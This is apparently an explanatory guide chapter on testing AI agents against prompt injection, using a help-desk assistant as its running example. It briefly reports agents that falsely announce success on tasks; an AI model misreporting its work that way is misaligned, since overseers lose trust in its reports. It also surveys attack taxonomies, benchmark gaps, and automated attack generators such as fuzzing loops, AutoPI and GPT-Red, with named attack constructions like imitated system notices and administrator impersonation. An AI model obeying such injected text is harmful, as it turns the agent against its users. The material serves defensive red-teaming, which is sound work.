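Attacks usually combine several techniques from a few classes. The median benchmark template uses three techniques from two classes, and 77% of templates use only one or two classes.

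Common agent benchmarks test even fewer constructions than these totals suggest. InjecAgent and ASB test two of the six classes, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn test four. None of these benchmarks includes scenario framing, so a model could resist every template in them and still obey a ticket that describes the exchange as a game. Only two sources cover all six classes with real injections, and they have just 154 and 20 templates.

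The competitors disguised their text far more often than the benchmark writers did. They had good reason to, because the assistant's defences included classifiers that inspect text. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions from the two competitions in the corpus succeeded, so the shares reflect attempts rather than successes, and they come from a single competition about e-mail. The result is still a good reason to add obfuscated attacks to a test set, especially if the target has an input filter.

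### Are six classes enough?

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic. They would add a seventh if attacks worked through a part of the text that no class covers, appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and needed a different kind of defence. They compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a new class. They matched 779 categories to at least one existing class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as how an attack is delivered or its goal.

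This test is fairly easy to pass, because the people who designed the classes also decided which categories didn't count. It does show that nearly half of the field's vocabulary describes something other than how an attack is constructed.

In another test, Damianakis and Psounis checked whether attacks with the same construction also form groups when a program compares their text. They instructed an embedding model to represent how each template was built, then grouped the results without using the labels. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match, the groups scored 0.51 against the PIAtlas labels. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

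However, the grouping rarely matched templates across benchmarks. Two templates with identical techniques but from different benchmarks landed in the same group 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark's wording evidently had a strong influence on the grouping. A red team therefore can't yet rely on this kind of grouping to tell whether a new attack repeats an old construction.

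### Mapping the families to OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS

Security standards do not agree on how to divide the attacks either. According to Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts them by tactic (the purpose of a step) and technique (the means). OWASP's entry on prompt injection sorts them by delivery, propagation and encoding. The three share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Of the three, only ATLAS has a category for structural spoofing, which includes much of role flip.

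OWASP's 2026 list is the easiest to compare with the six families because it has only ten entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives them in order. The matches below are judgements based on the names and definitions, because OWASP does not use the six labels.

| Family | Closest OWASP entries | Closest PIAtlas classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | All six |
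| Role flip | Prompt injection | Structural spoofing, scenario framing, output coercion |
| Few-shot contamination | Prompt injection, data and model poisoning | Structural spoofing for invented turns, none for wrong labels |
| Tool path abuse | Excessive agency, supply chain risks | None |
| Retrieval taint | Vector and embedding weaknesses, data and model poisoning, misinformation | None |
| Output laundering | Improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure | None |

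The last three families have no PIAtlas class because PIAtlas leaves out delivery and goals. Two OWASP entries have no family of their own. Unbounded consumption concerns resource use, and hidden context exposure presumably includes system prompt leaks, which are a possible goal of prompt injection.

Comparing NIST and ATLAS adequately takes more detail than their organising principles provide. The OWASP guide maps its entries to both, and to OWASP's separate list for agents, so a team that records the OWASP entry for each finding can look up the equivalents in the guide.

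### An audit of 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. They merged these into the 2,521 attacks mentioned earlier and sorted them into a taxonomy with 507 entries. Of those entries, 77 are methods for generating attacks rather than types of attack. The taxonomy also has 106 entries that include no attack from the papers, which the researchers added from other security literature or their own reasoning about possible threats.

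Inconsistent names made the merging difficult. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that repeatedly changes tokens in a string to make a model more likely to comply, appears under 29 names across 376 papers. AutoDAN, another method for generating jailbreaks, has 11 names across 259 papers. A red team that collects attacks by name could run the same method many times and mistake the repetition for variety.

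Iyer and colleagues then placed the entries in a grid with four targets and six techniques. Each technique corresponds to the layer of defence it gets past. Obfuscation, for example, gets past input filters, and persuasion gets past safety training. The numbers below are counts of taxonomy entries. Letters mark the cells tested by InjecAgent (I), AgentDojo (A) and HarmBench (H), a benchmark of harmful output.

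| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Availability | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, and HarmBench covers two of its four cells only partly. Three more benchmarks of harmful output add no cells. Iyer and colleagues' grid puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells and HarmBench in four others, although they claim that the three main benchmarks don't overlap at all.

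The 25% figure gives every cell the same weight. The covered cells contain about 80% of the entries, so the benchmarks look much more complete when cells are weighted by entries. Iyer and colleagues object that this weighting rewards benchmarks for testing what researchers already study most, whether or not it is the most dangerous. That's a fair objection, but counting cells has problems too. Five cells contain no known attack type, and a benchmark can cover a cell without testing most of the attacks in it.

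One of the empty cells is for the theft of private information through indirect injection, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test and EchoLeak achieved in a real product. Iyer and colleagues probably filed such attacks under systems and tools, because they count an attack as hijacking when it requires the model to act. The exact percentage therefore depends on how the grid's categories are defined. The gap in the availability row depends less on those definitions, since none of the six benchmarks tests any attack on availability.

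### What the six families leave out

Denial-of-service attacks make a system slow, expensive or unavailable. At the help desk, a malicious ticket might make the assistant run a long series of searches. Tool path abuse covers that case, but not one where the model wastes money by reasoning at length without calling any tool. Iyer and colleagues cite published attacks that multiplied token use by 46 and response time by 100. A test for denial of service has to measure tokens, time and cost per request, and it needs its own spending limit.

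Attacks through images and sound fall partly outside the families. An instruction written in a screenshot is an ordinary injection delivered as an image, so a tester can reuse a marker-word test by attaching it to a ticket as an image. The families don't cover attacks that alter pixels or audio without including any readable instruction, and neither does PIAtlas. Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy includes them but puts 126 image attacks into a single entry, so even a taxonomy with hundreds of entries can be too coarse for planning tests.

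Optimised token strings have no family of their own because optimisation is a search method. An attacker might use such a string in a jailbreak, a ticket or a document meant for the search index. PIAtlas usually classifies the string itself as obfuscation. A test record should note the search method too, since a perplexity filter that catches a random-looking string may miss the same request in ordinary prose.

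The six families also barely cover jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They refined the list with 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked a small Italian language model, using about three adversarial prompts per conversation. Such attacks can build up over several turns that each look harmless alone.

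The list by Giarrusso and colleagues covers jailbreak prompts, so it has no family for tool misuse or unsafe handling of output. It also divides some techniques differently from PIAtlas. Giarrusso and colleagues classify splitting a request into fragments as cognitive overload, while PIAtlas classifies it as obfuscation. Two teams that use different lists could therefore report different coverage for the same tests.

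The six families cover only attacks on a system whose model has finished training, so they exclude poisoned training data and altered weights. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of attack on training and left them out of their taxonomy for the same reason.

### Technique coverage

Damianakis and Psounis propose technique coverage as a measure to report alongside the attack success rate:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack / all techniques in the catalogue

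If a help-desk team succeeds with five of PIAtlas's 34 techniques, its technique coverage is 15%. A high value means many kinds of attack work. A low value is harder to interpret because it could reflect a strong target or a weak red team. The team should therefore also report how many techniques it tried. Five successes after trying all 34 techniques suggest a much stronger system than five successes after trying eight.

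A search can have a higher attack success rate and still cover fewer techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison of two searches from the red-teaming system ASPIRE, which counts combinations of consequence, method and environment rather than PIAtlas techniques. One search kept reusing what had worked and reached a success rate of 45.5%, but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The other kept exploring and found 81, with a success rate of 40.0%. A developer who fixed only the vulnerabilities found by the first search would leave many of those found by the second open.

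Missing techniques can also make a system look safer than it is. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best available attack from class c. If a test includes only the classes in a set S, chosen from the full set C, then

min over c ∈ S of R_c ≥ min over c ∈ C of R_c

The left side is the worst result the test can find, and the right side is the worst result among all classes. They are equal only if the test includes a class on which the target does worst.

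Google's result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, mentioned earlier, suggests how large this gap can be. With 150 attempts per scenario, the model withstood a general adaptive search in 60% of tool-use scenarios, but withstood fabricated turns alone (turn injection) in only 36%.

At least 24% of scenarios therefore had a working attack that the general search missed. The search may have spread its attempts across many techniques without pursuing turn injection far enough. A red team can guard against this by setting aside some attempts for each class, then giving more to any class that shows early success.

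The result covers one model, and Damianakis and Psounis cite it from Google DeepMind's safety report on a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. The two attackers may also have differed in more than the techniques they could use. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report, thezvi praises Argon's resistance to injection but complains that Google sometimes changed the measure or the older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. The review's clearest example of this concerns flattery, not prompt injection.

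Google's newer models do much better on at least one test. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.7% for Argon on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, and no successful attacks on its successor, Carbon. Without results by technique, however, readers cannot tell from a score of zero whether the benchmark included the attack that would have worked best.

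### A short list or a single-axis taxonomy?

The six families are useful mainly because they correspond to different parts of an application. Retrieval taint is a problem for whoever runs the index, tool path abuse for whoever sets permissions, and output laundering for whoever writes the code that displays answers. A help-desk team can use the families to plan tests and assign repairs without first learning 34 techniques and the rules for telling them apart.

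Real incidents also support a list that includes delivery and effects. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 incidents disclosed from 2024 to 2026 and found that none used more than three of their classes. Every incident used instruction manipulation, and many also depended on a trick in delivery or display, such as a hidden comment on a page or an image that carried data out. A team that varied only the wording of its attacks could miss those weaknesses. The set is small and mostly involves systems with tools, so it doesn't show that rarer constructions are harmless.

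A single-axis taxonomy is better for measuring than the six families. The attack on the password page would count towards three of the six, so one successful test would record a success in half of them. In PIAtlas, a team can count each construction in that attack once, whatever page or ticket carried it. The team can then compare two attackers, or the same system before and after a repair. The disadvantages are that the PIAtlas classes come from one research team and don't cover false content, permissions or where stolen data goes.

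For the help desk, the families are the better starting point, with attacks on availability and attacks through images added. Testers can then take the construction entry in each test record from PIAtlas. A team with little time could run one test per family and then vary the construction, starting with the e-mail tool, where a successful attack would do the most damage.

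## How does a model generate new variants of an attack?

A help-desk team that records the delivery, construction and goal of each test separately can see which combinations it has not tried, but writing the missing attacks by hand takes time. Google DeepMind (2025) automated its tests of Gemini partly because manual searches are slow and models change quickly. In an automated search, a language model writes variants of a known attack, called a seed. Other software runs the variants against the target and checks the results.

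The method comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software that dates from 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until it fails. It can alter a file by flipping single bits, but random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to make changes that keep the text meaningful.

### The mutation loop

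The search repeats the same few steps until it has used up its budget:

```
pool = approved seeds
while budget remains:
    seed    = choose a seed from pool
    change  = choose a kind of change
    variant = apply change to seed
    if variant is invalid or a near-duplicate:
        discard it and continue
    result  = run the target on variant in staging
    verdict = judge result against the test goal
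    record seed, change, variant, result and verdict
    if variant did better or reached something new:
        add it to pool
```

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a simple way to search for new variants, in which a program adds random tokens to an injection and keeps them only if they make the attack more likely to succeed. This requires probability scores from the target model. Another of Google's attacks uses only the target's text output, which is usually all that a company renting its model can see.

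When the only feedback is whether an attack succeeded, and nearly all attacks fail, there is little basis for choosing one seed over another. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system for finding indirect injections. The system tests each variant on many tasks and gives extra credit for tasks that no earlier attack had broken. A variant that breaks two new tasks out of ten can therefore outscore one that breaks three already broken by earlier attacks.

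AgentVigil also has to decide how often to return to a good seed. It uses a standard rule called UCB1, which in its usual form gives seed i the priority

priority(i) = sᵢ + c·√(ln N / nᵢ)

where sᵢ is the seed's score, nᵢ is how often the search has used it, N is the total number of uses, and c sets the weight given to seeds with few uses. Suppose c is 0.2 and the pool has two seeds, one with a score of 0.40 after 20 uses and one with 0.30 after two uses. Their priorities are 0.48 and 0.55, so the search next tries the seed with the lower score, because two uses say little about how good it is.

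### Changes that preserve the family

AgentVigil and PromptFuzz generate variants in the same five ways. They shorten a seed, expand it, rephrase it, combine it with another seed, or write a similar text with different content. A red team can also translate a seed or move it to another channel, for example from a ticket to a manual page.

Whether a variant stays in its family depends on what the family's name describes. Retrieval taint is named for its entry point, so a reworded variant still belongs if the search retrieves it, but a variant moved into the chat window does not. Role flip and few-shot contamination are named for how the text is constructed, and rewording can remove that construction. If a family is named for an effect, a variant belongs only if it produces the same effect when run, which nobody can confirm from the text alone.

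| Change | What usually stays the same | How the family can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | The request and the channel | Plain wording removes an imitated speaker, which ends a role flip. |
| Shorten | The request | Cutting the planted examples ends few-shot contamination. |
| Expand | The original construction | An added system notice makes the attack a role flip as well. |
| Combine | Parts of both seeds | The variant may belong to both families, or to neither if it loses a key part. |
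| Translate | The request and the channel | The search may no longer retrieve a page written in another language. |
| Move channel | The wording | A ticket text placed in a manual page becomes retrieval taint. |

Imitated reasoning lost most of its effect when Ye and colleagues reworded it in ordinary prose. Recording those variants as role flips would make the target look more resistant to role flip than it was. The loop should therefore assign each variant to a family based on its finished text and channel, and also on its result if the family's name describes an effect.

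### Ten seeds and 200 candidates

Suppose the help-desk team starts with ten seeds, each asking the assistant to write a marker word. The generator applies five kinds of change to each seed and writes four variants per change:

10 × 5 × 4 = 200 candidates

The team then removes 60 near-duplicates, which leaves 140 candidates. If it runs each candidate three times, the removal saves 180 of 600 runs. The invented figures below show how the removals might be distributed.

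| Change | Candidates | Near-duplicates removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Shorten | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Expand | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Combine | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Translate | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The generator wrote the same number of variants for each change, but the final set has almost three times as many translations as rephrasings. A single success rate for all 140 variants would mostly reflect the changes that produce the most distinct text, so the team should report a rate for each change.

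Before the program looks for near-duplicates, it should replace the request in each variant with a placeholder, because different constructions can look alike when they all contain the same long request. It should also compare channels, because the same sentence in a ticket and in a manual page makes two different tests.

PromptFuzz uses a first batch of this kind to plan the rest of its search. It gives every seed and every kind of change an equal number of trials and ranks them by success. It then devotes most of its trials to the best seeds and favours the changes that worked. After two hours of work, its attacks placed seventh among more than 4,000 accounts in a prompt injection competition. The drawback is that PromptFuzz never retries a seed that does badly in the first batch, even if one more change would have made it work.

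### From generated questions to archives

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another. (This Perez is not the one who wrote the early injection paper with Ribeiro.) Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in *GPT-Red* (2026) that early attacker models of this kind had narrow goals and few environments to train in.

GPTFuzzer, published in 2023, applied the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks. It assumed that the attacker controls the whole prompt and that the target answers in a single turn. AgentVigil adapted the loop to indirect injection, which is harder because the attacker controls only a piece of outside text and the agent may take several steps before acting on it.

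Both systems keep a pool of good attacks, and the pool can fill up with versions of the same attack. Rainbow Teaming, published in 2024, replaced the pool with a grid. One axis lists categories of risk and the other lists styles of attack, and each cell holds only the best attack found for that combination. A new variant is compared only with the attack in its own cell, so a weak attack is kept if it is the only one of its kind.

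In the help desk example, the grid's rows could be test goals and its columns constructions. Suppose ten imitated system notices each get the assistant to send a fake record more often than the only successful translated request does. A pool that keeps only the ten best attacks would drop the translated request, but the grid would keep both it and the best of the notices because they are in different columns.

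*T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for attacks on agents that use tools, organized as a grid of eight kinds of risk and eight styles of attack. The search adapts a successful attack from one cell to another cell chosen at random, so empty cells also get attempts. Each attack is made through the user's request and succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful action.

After 300 prompts in each of five tool environments, *T-MAP* had found a fully successful attack on an agent built on GPT-5-mini for 57.8% of cells on average. A version modelled on Rainbow Teaming, which did not analyse the agent's tool calls, found one for 32.5%. These figures don't measure how often a single attempt works. The same model wrote and judged the attacks, so it may have made errors that a separate judge might catch.

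### What the systems change and observe

AgentVigil and T-MAP rewrite attack text. PIMiner, the system in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), also builds up written advice on how to attack. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) changes the ordinary user's request and leaves the planted text unchanged.

| System | What it changes | Feedback it uses |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | The wording of an injection | Success or failure on each task, with credit for newly broken tasks |
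| T-MAP | A user's request to the agent | The agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results |
| PIMiner | An injection and a library of strategies | Full runs during training, but only the final output and success or failure in later tests |
| PI-Hunter | A harmless user request | The retrieved text, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls |

T-MAP uses its extra feedback in two ways. One model compares a successful run with a failed one and looks for the causes of each result. The system also counts how often one tool call leads successfully to another. If the help desk's assistant can search tickets but always fails to export them, later attacks can avoid the export tool.

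PIMiner keeps a file for each strategy, recording where the strategy worked, where it failed, and some examples. For a new target, it loads only the few strategies that seem relevant and refines an attack over about ten attempts. It succeeded in 42.9% of 21 held-out IPI Arena scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. These files let PIMiner reuse experience without retraining a model, but Damianakis and Psounis report that two of its seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples it learns from.

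PI-Hunter instead searches for ordinary requests that would expose an injection already in the data. If a tester plants a marker-word instruction in a closed ticket from last year, a request for today's tickets will not retrieve it, but a new employee's request for the full history of printer faults might. Once PI-Hunter finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that text or its source so that the search continues elsewhere. A help-desk team could use both approaches, since an attack that works on the model is harmless until a request brings it into the context.

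### AutoPI's sweep and refinement

AutoPI, from Damianakis and Psounis, starts from their PIAtlas taxonomy, so it can try kinds of attack that no successful seed contains. It needs no training and observes only the agent's visible behaviour and whether the attack succeeded. In each scenario, AutoPI works through up to three phases:

1. It tries a fixed seed, which on AgentDojo is the benchmark's own attack text.
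2. It sweeps the taxonomy, writing one short injection for each of 132 sub-techniques. (PIAtlas lists 131, and AutoPI adds an entry for a technique that has none.)
3. It refines the failures, writing up to three variants of each failed injection with the same construction.

During refinement, a judge model reads each failed run and picks a cause from a fixed list, for example that the agent treated the text as data or flagged it as out of place. The judge does not suggest a fix, so the generator must find one without changing the construction. The generator also sees the surrounding document, which helps it match the style. The search in each scenario stops at the first success or after 529 attempts (1 + 132 × 4).

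In another configuration, AutoPI skips the sweep and rewrites the fixed seed up to 600 times. Damianakis and Psounis compared both configurations with PIMiner, AutoDojo's attack generator and Climbing the Hill, a model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios broken |
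|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed, one attempt | No | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | No | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, seed rewriting | No | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | Yes | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | No | 21 | 62.2%, without the hardest suite |

For the last column, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had the same computing budget, including training, as AutoPI's sweep. Seed rewriting used about three quarters of that budget, and AutoDojo used about three times its share. Leaving out the hardest suite, as AutoDojo does, raises AutoPI's results to 73.6% for the sweep and 86.9% for seed rewriting. The technique counts come from longer runs that gave the rival attackers more attempts.

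The sweep therefore found the widest range of working techniques but broke only about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill. The success rate of over 70% quoted earlier for AutoPI combines the sweep with seed rewriting. Rewriting a strong seed is the better way to show that an assistant can fail, while the sweep is more useful for finding what to repair. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks claimed some kind of authority, so a long list of them would mostly document one weakness.

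Seed rewriting also depends on the seed. On AgentDojo, 99% of its successful attacks kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and it found no new techniques after the hundredth attempt. The same seed, reused unchanged, broke none of the 41 IPI Arena scenarios. Rewrites of it broke 12, and the sweep broke 14. The trained attackers did slightly better. PIMiner broke 16, and Climbing the Hill broke 15.

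Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. Of 97 scenarios, each version of AutoPI broke six (6.2%), while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each. AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run. The fixed seed alone broke four of the 97, so hundreds of further attempts per scenario added only two. Differences of one or two scenarios are too small to rank the attackers. All of them ran on open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker model might break more.

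### The circularity objection

Damianakis and Psounis designed both AutoPI and the PIAtlas list. AutoPI writes its attacks from the list, and they count its successes by the same list. A system told to try every entry will tend to score well on such a count, even if its attacks are not especially varied in other ways.

They checked for this problem in three ways. First, they ignored the construction AutoPI intended and had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text three times, without showing it which attacker wrote the text. A label normally counted if at least two of the three runs gave it. Only 73% of the successful texts from the sweep were labeled with the sub-technique AutoPI had asked for, so the labels don't simply repeat its instructions.

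The second comparison used equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. Random samples of 98 successes contained an average of 22.9 techniques for AutoPI's sweep, 20.4 for PIMiner, 18.9 for AutoDojo and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. AutoPI still led, but by much less than 31 to 22.

The third check does not use PIAtlas at all. They replaced the attacker's request in each text with placeholders, converted the texts into vectors, and averaged the distance between all pairs:

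d = average of (1 − sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)) over all pairs i < j

where sim is cosine similarity and xᵢ is the vector of text i. A higher value means more varied attacks. With one embedding model, AutoPI's sweep scored 0.47 and PIMiner 0.45. With another, PIMiner led. On scenarios that the fixed seed had not broken, AutoPI's sweep led with both models.

These checks answer part of the objection by showing that the labels reflect more than AutoPI's intentions and that AutoPI's attacks are more varied on the harder scenarios. On the full set, however, the only measure independent of PIAtlas shows no clear winner. About 10% of the scenarios PIMiner broke and 5% of those Climbing the Hill broke also went unlabelled, mostly because a safety filter blocked the labelling model, so the technique counts for both methods may be slightly low. A count based on another research team's taxonomy would be a better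 test, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet run AutoPI with one.

### Why searches collapse onto a few tricks

A search rewarded only for success tends to return to whatever worked before. Suppose fake error messages succeed in 40% of help-desk tests and every other construction succeeds in 5%. A loop that always picks the most successful seeds will soon produce little except fake error messages. Its success rate rises with each round, but after the first few successes the team learns nothing new.

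*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The system keeps a map of the routes by which outside text could reach a harmful action, and marks each one as untested, working or blocked. One part explores untested routes, and another exploits promising ones. Each vulnerability, such as an unauthorised e-mail caused by a fake to-do item in a calendar, counts once, however many wordings of the attack succeed.

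| Search | Success rate per test | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the exploiting search could use only the candidates that ASPIRE had listed before testing began. The combined result still suggests that a team can have a higher success rate and more variety at once. Most other attackers in the same study stayed below 1%, but their rates are not comparable with ASPIRE's, because ASPIRE also writes the user's harmless request, while the other attackers had to work with fixed ones.

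A team that looks only at success rates can also underestimate a defence. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the defence MELON removed 18.8% of ASPIRE's unique vulnerabilities, and another, PI-Guard, removed 12.5%. Yet MELON lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo only from 52.4% to 51.0%, while PI-Guard lowered it to 42.0%.

The choice of attacker model matters too. He and colleagues measured how evenly ASPIRE's vulnerabilities were spread over K categories with normalised entropy:

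H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

where p₁ is the share in the first category, and so on. The value is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if everything falls into one category. For example, 20 successes divided equally among four goals score 1, while a split of 17, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.42. For the consequences of its attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker scored 0.90 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 0.59. Their methods were about equally varied (0.78 and 0.77), so a check on methods alone would have missed the collapse.

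### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI saw the same collapse in GPT-Red, an attacker model it trains by self-play. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and one place to put text, such as a tool result. It can try drafts on the defending model before it submits a final attack. The attacker gets a reward if that attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender gets one if it resists and finishes its original task. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent over time.

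In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker, GPT-Red, often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. Wallace and colleagues tested an early version by taking attacks it had found against one of nine defenders and trying them on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to find weaknesses specific to each model.

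The finished attacker was trained from GPT-5.5 using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so few red teams could copy the method. It found the imitated-reasoning attack independently of Ye and colleagues. In the IPI Arena scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it outperformed the human competitors. It also posed as an administrator and got a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

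OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. This training gave GPT-5.6 some advantage in a later exercise based on the IPI Arena scenarios, where GPT-Red's average success rate against it was below 4%. Anthropic reported 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results do not conflict, because Anthropic's figure is the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts on a different benchmark.

### Google's reward for new techniques

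Google uses the reward to address collapse. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a red-teaming system rewarded for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than rewording old ones. Google has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders cannot check how varied the attacks are.

A reward for variety can also fail if the measure is too simple. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which attacker models raised their diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant openings. Similarly, a help-desk team that uses text distance to choose variants could end up with 140 texts that differ on the surface but share one construction. Counting techniques instead avoids this problem, but a technique missing from the catalogue is then not counted.

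### What narrow attacks do to a defence

Developers often train the next model on the attacks a red team finds, so a narrow search can weaken the defence as well as the test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the experiment mentioned under prompt injection, in which training on attacks clustered around two templates made a model more vulnerable to an unseen family. It concludes that successful attacks do not automatically make useful training data.

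The paper's training method rewards the attacker for using a variety of ways to make an injected task look like part of the user's task. It also trains the defending model to reason, before each action, about whether it serves the user's task. Compared with training on attacks alone, adding this reasoning lowered the success rate of fixed attacks held out of training from 19.6% to 4.2%, and of an adaptive search from 40.0% to 27.5%. Those gains come from the reasoning, so they don't show how much the wider range of attacks helped.

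There is less evidence that variety itself improves a defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite work on jailbreaks in which models resisted unseen attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more skills. They have not trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is still untested whether AutoPI's wider coverage improves defences against prompt injection.

A developer can at least check for the harm by keeping some kinds of attack out of training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI held back all of agentic coding and used it only for evaluation. A help-desk team could do the same by training or tuning its defences on attacks in tickets and testing them on attacks in manual pages. If the attacks in manual pages succeed more often afterwards, the new defence has probably learned something too specific to tickets.

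## What must human reviewers decide?

The help-desk team now has 140 distinct variants to run against the assistant in staging. Programs and models can do much of the checking, but people still have to make some of the decisions.

| Question | What a program can do | What a model can do | What a person decides, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the variant in scope? | Check the target, channel and date against the permission | Spot a request that has drifted from the approved goal | Unclear cases, because the team answers to the system's owner |
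| Is it safe to run? | Confirm that mail can reach only the test mailbox | Pick out variants that mention deletion or outside addresses | Whether to run those variants, because a later review cannot undo damage |
| Is it new? | Remove near-identical texts | Label the construction | Disputed labels, because differently worded texts can share a construction |
| Did it reach its goal? | Check the mailbox or another system record | Sort answers whose meaning matters | Flagged cases and a sample of the rest, because judges make both kinds of error |
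| Was the cause the one claimed? | Rerun the variant with one part removed | Suggest a likely cause | Which parts to remove, because several explanations may fit |
| How severe is it? | List the permissions involved | Propose a rating | The final rating, because it depends on what the company could lose |
| Does it reproduce? | Repeat the run in fresh sessions | Compare differently worded answers | How many successes matter, because one leak in twenty may be too many |

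A program can settle a question when the answer is in a system record, such as the contents of the test mailbox. A model is useful for sorting many texts by meaning, as long as someone checks its errors.

### One variant under review

One of the 140 variants is a ticket in Spanish. It asks the assistant to end its summary with the marker word, and claims that the printer's warranty requires this.

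Before the run, a program confirms that the Spanish ticket will go to staging and that its request matches the approved goal. The closest existing test is an English ticket with the same warranty claim, but a reviewer keeps the Spanish one because an input filter might recognise the request only in English.

The assistant then writes a summary that ends with the marker word, and the judge flags it. The reviewer reads the whole answer to check whether the assistant followed the request or only quoted it in a warning.

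The test record lists the warranty claim as the cause. The team checks this by running the ticket again without the claim, then running the English version. If the Spanish ticket works equally often without the claim, the claim probably contributed little. The generator's instructions are weak evidence of the cause because, as with AutoPI, the finished text may lack the construction they called for.

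A marker word is harmless, so the reviewer rates the weakness by what else it would allow. If the same ticket can also trigger the e-mail tool, the finding is serious, because any customer can open a ticket. The rating should also record who could cause the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it.

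For tests with the e-mail tool, the mailbox is better evidence than the assistant's account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the system's records show otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. Model judges that read the agents' transcripts often missed the false reports. A judge reviewing the help-desk assistant could similarly record a leak because the assistant claims to have sent an e-mail that was never sent.

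### Why reviewers must sample unflagged variants

Suppose the judge flags 28 of the 140 variants and reviewers confirm 21 of those flags. In the other seven, the assistant quoted the marker word but did not follow the request. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 75%.

If the reviewers checked only the variants that the judge flagged, they would find its false alarms but not the successes it missed. They therefore also draw 40 of the 112 unflagged variants at random and find two successes. In both, the assistant wrote the marker word in a ticket note, but the judge had read only the answer to the employee.

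missed successes ≈ 112 × 2/40 = 5.6

all successes ≈ 21 + 5.6 = 26.6

recall ≈ 21/26.6 = 79%

Recall is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The estimate of 5.6 is rough because it depends on two cases, but it still shows that reporting 21 successes would have understated the problem. The two cases also reveal a fault that the team can fix by giving the judge the ticket notes as well.

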